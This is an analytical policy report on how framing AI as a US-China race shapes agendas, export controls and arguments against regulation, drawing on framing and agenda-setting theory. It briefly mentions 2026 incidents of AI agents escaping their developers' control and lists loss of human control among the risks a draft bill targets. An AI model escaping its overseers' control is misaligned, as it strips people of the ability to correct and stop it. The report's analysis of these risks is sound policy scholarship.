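# AI as a race: how the framing shapes policy agendas and what it leaves out

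## What a frame, an agenda and an existential question are

The "AI race" is a common way of describing how states, above all the United States and China, develop artificial intelligence (AI). It presents their efforts as a contest that one of them will win by being first or becoming dominant. James Lewis, in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observes that people who declare an arms race usually want to increase spending, criticise those in office, or bring about measures against a perceived risk. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. The dangers it names include corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

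Describing AI as a race matters to policy only if it changes what governments consider and do. For example, it could affect whether a government requires developers to test a powerful AI model before releasing it.

In the autumn of 2026, US politicians disagreed about how to regulate AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. In October the AI developer Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. It would also let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more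 than 50 people or of causing more than US$1 billion in damage. By contrast, President Trump's earlier Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

An official who thinks of AI as a race will ask whether any such rule would slow their side down. They will count the weeks lost to a rival and tolerate a test only if it is quick or voluntary. An official who thinks of AI as a danger that rivals share will ask what failure the rule would catch. Anthropic's draft fits the second question because it names the failures, which The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* lists as a biological weapon, an AI going beyond human control, and a cyberattack.

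Both questions are reasonable. A test that catches nothing does not justify a week's delay, and a week may matter if a hostile state uses it well. The same person can ask both. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block models. In that proposal he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the next sentence he argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

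### Frames

The two officials are using different frames. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). People who do this define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not contain all four. His example was the Cold War frame in American news, in which reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

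Applied to AI, the four functions come out roughly as follows.

| | Race frame | Shared-danger frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A rival state may get the most capable AI first | A very capable AI may cause a catastrophe that no state escapes |
| Cause | The rival's effort, and delay at home | Developers building what they cannot control, under pressure to hurry |
| Judgement | Falling behind is irresponsible | Gambling with everyone's safety is irresponsible |
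| Remedy | Build faster and hold the rival back | Test, set limits and agree on restraint |

Entman's best-known evidence for the influence of frames is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72 percent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by deaths, so that the first became "400 people will die", only 22 percent chose it. Both programmes save 200 lives on average under either wording.

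The AI case differs from that result because the race frame and the shared-danger frame bring different considerations to mind, rather than restating one set of outcomes in two ways. Entman's other example is closer to the AI case. Survey respondents mostly supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and mostly supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He noted that someone with firm views on civil liberties might still reject testing, however the pollster worded the question. Frames can exist in the speaker, the text, the audience and the wider culture, and finding one in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

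Entman's account of omission is the part most relevant to the AI race. He argued that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites tacitly agreed not to call for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The news offered two remedies, either war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Journalists did not treat critics of both remedies as newsworthy, so the critics won few adherents and elites felt no pressure to consider other options. Whether the race frame has excluded options in the same way is an empirical question. It cannot have excluded them completely, since members of Congress were openly proposing to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) in September 2026, and newspapers reported it.

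### Agendas

The political scientist John Kingdon defines an agenda as the list of subjects or problems that officials are paying attention to, as cited in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which issues get onto that list. Attention and resources are limited, as Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, so the list is short, and some issues that reach it never lead to a policy.

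The term "agenda-setting" owes much to a small study of the 1968 presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in the news and among voters was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones. The hypothesis behind the study was that the press has little power over what people think but is, in a phrase the paper borrows, "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

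McCombs and Shaw did not claim to have proved that the news shaped voters' priorities. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and both might have been responding to the same events. But they argued that few voters could observe a national campaign except through the media. They also checked whether the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate were closer to the news about their own side or to the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, they were closer to the news as a whole. Still, the paper lists only five named campaign issues, so the very high figures come from comparing short rankings. The figures also concern what voters thought important, which is different from what a government takes up.

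*Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) summarises Kingdon's account of government agendas, first published in 1984. In this account, three largely independent streams have to meet during a brief "window of opportunity". In the problem stream, attention shifts suddenly to a problem, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions and make their colleagues more receptive to them, often before there is a problem for them to solve. In the politics stream, those in power gain the motive and the opportunity to act. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to join the three streams, but he compared them to surfers, who have to wait for a big wave because they cannot make one.

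The testing rule fits this scheme well. By the autumn of 2026, a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control had supplied the problem. A solution was also available, because Anthropic had been advocating its framework to lawmakers since June. The politics lagged because Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections and Trump had dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces". On this reading, the race frame would mainly affect the third stream, politics, by giving politicians a reason not to act even when they can see the problem and have a proposed solution.

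But almost anything fits this scheme. Cairney and Jones attribute the approach's popularity partly to its low barrier to entry, and found that most applications engage with policy theory only superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report complaints that researchers use its terms without agreeing on their meaning. The scheme is useful for deciding where to look for a frame's effect, but the fact that a case fits it is weak evidence that the frame had one.

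### Questions that never come up

Some issues are kept off the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this "nondecision-making". It occurs when dominant values, accepted rules of the game, power relations among groups and instruments of force, singly or together, prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. They distinguished it from deciding not to act. Executive Order 14409 is therefore not a non-decision by their definition, because the president considered mandatory licensing and rejected it. In a non-decision, nobody in government would ever have had to say yes or no.

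Their illustration came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town, "Springdale". The town's school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that most of its leaders were not professionals like themselves. So they kept quiet. No one had ruled against them, and the leaders who benefited from their silence may not have noticed it.

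The obvious objection is that nobody can observe something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that an observer can still find the latent issue and the bias in values and procedures that suppresses it. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, complained that no one, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions, and that the necessary data were hard or impossible to obtain. He also thought they had since stretched the term so far that every win by a decision-maker counted as a non-decision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) added that the concept conflates covert control by particular people with a general bias that nobody directs.

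These criticisms apply to AI. Suppose a government's AI strategy doesn't mention the chance of human extinction. The race frame may have kept the subject out, or the drafters may have thought it remote, silly or somebody else's job, or never thought of it at all. The strategy would read the same in each case. To show that the race frame kept the subject out, a researcher would need to find people who wanted to raise the question and show that the race argument stopped or deterred them. Failing that, it can help to find a similar body that had similar information but no race frame, and that did take up the question.

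The proposed ban on superintelligence shows how easily the label "suppression" can mislead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bills in September 2026, and the leadership of each chamber sent them to committee. If the bills stay there, the reason may be suppression, or the sponsors may lack the votes.

### Competition, technology race and arms race

The word "race" covers several situations, which differ in what the parties seek, whether there is a finish line, and whether one side's gain is the other's loss.

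| | What each side seeks | Finish line | One side's gain the other's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Income, market share, technical standing | None | Often not; both can grow |
| Technology race | To reach a capability first and keep the advantage | Yes, or the contestants believe so | As to the prize, yes; an accident may hurt both |
| Arms race | Military superiority, or at least parity | None fixed; one build-up prompts another | In relative strength, yes; in a war both may lose |

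Lewis traces the idea of an arms race from the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century, through the rearmament of the 1930s, to the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. In these races, one side built weapons and the others matched it, and anyone could count the battleships or missiles to see who led. He argues that AI is different because it is mainly a business competition, with dozens of private companies pursuing profit. There is also little agreement on which statistics matter, so people can select the ones that support the story they want. His claim that AI "is not a weapon" and is not easily made lethal is more doubtful, given that a leading developer has drafted a law whose triggers include biological weapons and cyberattacks.

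*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. It finds that scholars tend to avoid "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, though many accept that an arms race in military AI may be under way within the wider contest. The broader term "technology race" lets them combine two older models. One is nuclear rivalry, with its security dilemma in which a state weighs its power against the risk of catastrophe. The other is the patent race, in which competitors face uncertainty and a reward for moving first.

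The case for haste depends on what winning the race would bring. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly, then coming second is a disaster and haste is easy to defend. If there is no such prize, a developer that spends a few weeks on testing loses a few weeks of sales. And if the winner may lose control of what it has built, winning is itself dangerous, and including that risk in the payoffs changes the calculation again.

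### Five existential questions

In this report, existential questions are questions about human extinction or the permanent loss of human control through AI, including whether to build systems that could cause either. The following list is this report's own, and it is used later to check which of these questions governments ask in documents and negotiations.

1. Should anyone build systems that may escape human control? The Sanders and Casar bills answer no. A testing rule passes over the question, since it applies to a system that a developer has already decided to build.
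2. What chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and who consents to it? A figure alone would answer only half of this. The people exposed to the risk include the citizens of countries with no AI industry and no seat in the talks.
3. What would trigger a stop? Anthropic's draft sets thresholds of casualties and damage for blocking one model. Amodei has also written that his company would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely, which is a condition without a measurement attached.
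4. How could rivals verify restraint? A promise to pause is worth little to a government that cannot check whether the other side has paused too.
5. What follows if one side wins? Speakers who urge victory seldom have to describe the day after it: what the winner would do with its lead, what the loser would do on seeing defeat approach, and whether the winner would still control the system.

A document about AI in schools or tax offices can reasonably leave out all five questions. The omission is worth noting in texts that set national strategy for the most capable systems or that use the language of winning. A fair reading also has to record whether a text answers a question or only mentions it.

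### Three claims to keep apart

Critics of the race frame often make three claims at once. The weakest is that the frame is common, which a researcher can check by reading speeches, strategies and lobbying records. A stronger claim is that the frame changes agendas, leading governments to take up some questions and neglect others. Counting words can't show this, for the reasons Wolfinger gave, and because politicians who already want to build AI fast may use the race to justify it afterwards.

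The strongest claim is that changing the frame would change negotiating positions. A negotiating position is what a government demands, offers and refuses in talks, as distinct from its rhetoric. A president could call AI a common danger and still refuse inspections, or boast of winning while his envoys accept limits. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from the terms that governments propose or accept, and it has to rule out other causes of changes in those terms, such as a shift in relative strength, a frightening accident or a new leader.

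## How the race with China became a standard argument in Washington

American officials and companies have described AI as a race with China since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once. The fullest account of what followed is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news outlet Transformer. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses that the foundation also funded some of the institutions in the story, which is a conflict of interest.

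The article draws on an academic paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, so the article and the paper are not independent sources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) evidently cites the same paper, under the title "When the chips are down".

### From a Chinese plan to the Pentagon's budget

In one early American response, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest over AI with the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI was making a similar case in private. According to the New Yorker, as reported by Transformer, he warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match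 it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used the race with China as an argument against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which concerned the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He had also prepared notes in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes these notes, in which he called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. Facebook faced the threat of privacy law and antitrust action, and the race argument could be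 used against both without any theory about superintelligence.

Defence companies used the same premise to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer notes that in this period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. The warnings may have helped, but the funding requests and contracts would look much the same if the Pentagon had already wanted AI.

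The argument gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI published its report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and industry insiders held many of the seats. The commission warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The export controls are harder to dismiss as self-serving than the other requests, because they cost American companies sales.

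### The chip controls of October 2022

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the speech that is usually taken as the rationale for the export controls (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He named three families of technology that he said would matter most over the coming decade. The first was computing, which included microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI. He expected eighty percent of America's success to depend on twenty percent of the technologies. The same month he said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in such technologies, a phrase that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats as the mandate for the new export rules. He also called export controls "a new strategic asset", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares them with the Western embargo on the Soviet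 bloc.

The rules followed in October and restricted China's access to the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models. According to Lawfare, they also barred Americans from servicing factories that make memory chips above set performance thresholds. Another provision aimed to stop exports to China of American goods, software or technology for developing or producing chipmaking equipment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the rules a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most capable systems. The government tightened them in 2023 and again in 2024.

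Events partly determined when officials acted. They wanted to move before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, then the newest AI chip, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In August 2022 the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and China responded with warships, aircraft and missile launches. A former official told the magazine that this created an "enabling environment" and made steps already well under way more urgent. In John Kingdon's terms, specialists had a solution ready, and the crisis created the political conditions for adopting it.

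Transformer writes that belief in an AGI race partly drove the 2022 controls, but also that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rules. In his speech, Sullivan justified leadership in computing by economic growth and military modernisation, neither of which depends on AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said in an interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024) that the administration's early AI work also predated ChatGPT and that its policy had been consistent throughout. The likeliest reading is that the controls had an ordinary military and economic rationale, that some of their designers also had AGI in mind, and that the AGI rationale grew stronger once the rules existed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar shift, in which people who worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing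 advanced AI came to worry about China in particular getting to AGI first.

By the end of Biden's term, three ideas had become popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas made chips the obvious target, since a rival without them could not build AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the resulting strategy as pushing China back as far as possible while propelling the United States towards AGI.

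*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the bluntest evidence of this thinking, a January 2025 passage from the news site Axios. Axios reported that Biden's "high command" had told its reporters in private that every move was calculated to keep China from getting there first, and that "nothing else matters". The phrase "nothing else matters" is the reporters' paraphrase of unnamed people. On the record, Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the policy was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively to keep it from becoming a conflict. Although convinced of the race, Biden's government did regulate AI a little, through an executive order on AI safety, and his farewell address called for both safeguards and American leadership.

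### One race, two opposite chip policies

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Biden had issued an order that "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

The new administration kept the race framing but changed what counted as winning. Several of its officials did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer reports. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software, rather than China's. By that definition, selling American chips abroad helps the United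 States win. Phenomenal World (2025) describes exporting this stack as the administration's new priority.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes two ideas of winning. If the contest is military, a government should guard its best systems and keep chips away from anyone who might pass them on. If it is economic, more like a race to secure oil than one to build a nuclear weapon, selling widely makes sense.

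| | Withhold the chips | Sell the chips |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI first, or keeping a military lead | The world uses American hardware, software and standards |
| Why chips matter | A rival cannot train the best models without them | Customers who build on American chips stay with American technology |
| Prominent advocates | Sullivan, Anthropic | Sacks, Nvidia |
| What would undercut it | Chinese developers catch up with fewer chips | Customers train rival models on them, or switch to Chinese chips anyway |

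Company executives disagreed over selling advanced chips to China. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls, but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports both views, along with the administration's plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world.

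In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip, to China. "This decision is nuts", Sullivan told the New York Times. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case made by critics like him depends on superintelligence being near, and that if it isn't, the United States is cutting its own suppliers out of the largest chip market. By May 2026 the government had cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, according to a Reuters headline cited in *The Closing Window* (2026).

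Each side also answered the other's race argument with one of its own. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warned that poorly explained controls were leading other countries to push out American suppliers, which would leave room for China. Critics also claimed that the controls only drive China to make its own chips. FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank, replied that Beijing had been investing heavily in a national chip industry since 2014, eight years before the rules.

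Whether an official will let Nvidia sell to China therefore depends on how near he thinks AGI is and what he thinks a lead in it would be worth. Knowing only that he believes in the race is almost no help in predicting his decision.

### The argument against regulation

In debates over domestic rules, the race framing has much more consistently favored opponents of regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists earlier measures that opponents argued would help China: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

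*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses tied unfettered development to American values and that a number of senators took up the connection. These speakers described China both as an unregulated rival that would overtake a regulated America and, incompatibly, as a warning of what regulation leads to. One speaker cautioned the senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach", by which he meant state control. The second description is more accurate on this point, since Beijing has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, also appealed to patriotism, but in support of regulation, which she wanted done in the "American way of putting things in place".

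Opponents of California's SB 1047 used the argument against a state bill in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and Transformer calls it the first American proposal to do so. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

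OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the federal government, a set of proposals for what became Trump's AI Action Plan, is the best single example of the argument. It mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI gives beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, increase government agencies' use of AI, and loosen copyright so that companies can train models on other people's work. It uses the same reason to oppose state regulation, arguing that state laws could impose burdensome requirements and "undermine" national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google, in its own submission, asked for federal pre-emption of state rules on the most advanced models, meaning that a federal law would override them.

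Abiri also quotes Anthropic's submission, in which the company supported strengthening American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, a more limited version of the testing rule it later drafted.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a much larger budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Earlier that month Senator Ted Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In announcing it, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the committee, also wanted to win against China. The moratorium did not become law, even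 though a House majority and much of the industry supported it, so the race argument is less powerful than some of its critics suppose.

Industry-backed groups continued to invoke the race with China in 2025. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about it, and its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 discouraged state regulation. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The money has drawn in a large share of lobbyists. *The Closing Window* cites a report titled "One in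 four federal lobbyists now work on AI". Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in June that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and left the matter to Congress, and that nobody was in any meaningful sense regulating the race.

### Abiri's three premises

Most critics of the race frame say that it is inaccurate or that cooperation would be better. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by removing risks, so a government should win first and make rules later. Few officials hold the view in this blunt form, and at Cruz's hearing Altman himself asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But a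 politician who cites the race to oppose every particular rule reaches the same result, and Abiri is right that this reasoning then needs three premises.

The first assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri disputes this by pointing to how fast the American lead shrank. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to how quickly the technology spreads. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold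 in two years, developers published many of their models openly, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed employers.

The best reply is that these tests measure the wrong thing. MMLU had become so easy that two models with near-perfect scores may still be far apart on a harder test. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* praises DeepSeek's work but argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute", and it expects Washington to tighten the chip rules once it takes the race more seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites the same tenfold advantage in computing power as Abiri and adds that it is growing. Abiri takes the figure as evidence that ten times the computing power made little difference, while the other two expect its effects to show later. Data that stops in early 2025 can't settle which reading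 is right.

The argument Abiri attacks also doesn't strictly require a lead to last. A short lead can be enough if its holder can use it decisively, for example to speed up AI research with AI until the lead compounds. Abiri acknowledges this and says that everything then depends on what the temporary advantage delivers.

The second premise is that rules cause serious delay. Abiri's counterexamples come mostly from other industries. When Britain's financial regulator let companies test products under supervision, the products reached the market 40 percent faster than through the usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58 percent. Abiri concedes that bad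 rules are costly and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act added over $50 billion a year to American banks' expenses.

These cases show that a well-designed rule can impose little burden, but not that the next AI rule will. The drug reviews became faster because the reforms gave the agency fixed deadlines and resources, which a legislature may not do for AI. The IBM figure is self-reported. One of Abiri's best examples also works against him. To show that China regulates too, he notes that Chinese officials held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they assessed it. Cruz and Altman fear exactly this kind of delay, even if, as Abiri says, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. His milder conclusion, that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does, is the sensible one.

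The replies to the first two premises weaken each other. If America's advantage in chips is large and growing, it has a few weeks to spare for testing, so the delay is a poor reason to refuse. If China is only weeks behind, the delay might lose America first place, but first place is worth little when the rival arrives weeks later anyway. The case for skipping tests is strong only if the lead is short and something decisive happens before China catches up. People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly believe both conditions hold. Sacks and Krishnan do not, so they have a weaker version of the argument against rules.

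The third premise is that winning the race makes a country safer on balance. Abiri groups the dangers of AI by when they would arise, following Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. The near-term dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Next is help for people who want to make biological weapons, and the long-term danger is AGI that nobody controls. Abiri argues that deregulation makes each of these dangers worse, because a capability that a company rushes out without safeguards soon reaches the adversary too.

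Amodei gave the strongest answer to this in the same testimony. He told the senators that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries who do not share American values. An American testing rule would not stop China's military from designing a weapon with a Chinese model. Abiri's point holds for dangers that start at home, such as an American model that is stolen, misused or beyond its developer's control, but it holds less well for a rival's own strength. Defenders of haste would therefore have to show that a rival's strength is the larger danger, but they usually repeat the slogan about beating China instead of making that comparison.

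### Why the argument spread

In their review of the literature on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that the framing rests mainly on treating AI as a matter of national security, and that critics say it serves technology firms and defence contractors. Both can be true, and at least five explanations for how the framing became standard have some support.

The rivalry itself is one reason the race with China became a standard argument. China fired missiles in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it planned to replace foreign chips before any American controls existed. It had that plan two years before Trump first took office, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan* that he had believed from the start that competition between the two countries was a defining feature of geopolitics.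 Someone who believes that will bring up the competition when discussing AI, even without lobbying. But rivalry alone does not explain why China comes up in an argument about copyright.

Commercial interest explains well why companies all talk about China. It also predicts where they disagree, which is a better test of the explanation. The AI Now Institute observes that export controls turned the race from an advantage for the whole industry into a "double-edged sword", because they closed a huge market to Nvidia. Chip sellers argued that America wins by selling chips. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wanted the controls tightened. Both positions are consistent with sincere belief as well as commercial interest, so the pattern can't show that anybody is insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival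 depended on beating China to AGI. Soon afterwards, perhaps simply because he believed his own argument, he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion.

Security budgets explain why contractors and the Pentagon invoke the race with China, but they explain little of its use in the fight over state laws. The argument's ease of use explains a good deal more. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret in DC" that anything with the word China attached can get done. Edelman, a speaker in the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, said that Americans lean on the race too heavily because it is simple, though he did not think it motivated most of US policy. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech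 War*, argue more generally that each power's technology policy comes from its own laws and institutions as well as from the threat abroad.

The remaining factor is sincere belief in AGI, which includes the awkward role of people who were worried about catastrophe. WIRED traced the key work on the 2022 controls to several officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, and at the White House science office. They included Tarun Chhabra, Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford and served on the 2021 commission. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had once given OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic.

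People in this circle feared that AI might escape control or help kill very large numbers of people, and some of them concluded that the United States therefore had to build it first. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" set out the reasoning. He described an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly, deny chips to their rivals, and then offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they became democratic. Rivals that refused would face a superior army equipped with AI.

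In a companion chapter, the AI Now Institute directly blames such thinking. It argues that warnings of existential risk present AI as all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race to keep it from China, and have led to increasingly aggressive export controls. The institute is hostile to the idea of AGI, so it was likely to be critical. But Transformer, which the foundation funds, names the same people and institutions, and it deserves some trust on that point because it is reporting against its own funder. Its verdict that the industry sold Washington a fiction warrants more caution. That judgement relies heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* both repeat it from him, so the four publications perhaps amount to fewer than two independent opinions.

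Worry about existential risk therefore entered US policy partly through the race frame, which complicates the idea that the frame keeps catastrophe off the agenda. Within that frame, however, policymakers paid much less attention to whether anyone should build AGI than to who would build it first.

Lobbying records show who used the China argument, when, against which bill and with whose money, as well as what a company said to one audience and left out for another. They cannot show that the argument caused the outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after a campaign about China, but Congress dropped the moratorium despite a similar campaign in its favour, so anyone who counts the veto as proof of the argument's power has to count the moratorium against it. The closest thing to testimony that the race argument silenced anyone is a single secondhand remark from Shanghai. Samm Sacks was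 at a conference there when the AI Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant told her that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Anthropic's turn in 2026

Amodei had told the Senate that a pause would arm America's adversaries, but by the autumn of 2026 he was asking for a slowdown and a law that could block dangerous models. He still did not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

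But he had changed his view of what the race required. In 2023 he gave the rival's strength as his reason not to stop, and in 2026 he cited it while also supporting mandatory risk assessments. This position may also serve Anthropic's interests, because a rich developer can afford tests that would put a smaller one out of business. It serves them less clearly than the requests of March 2025 did, though, because the first models that such a law could block would include Anthropic's own.

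## Whether the United States and China are racing for the same thing

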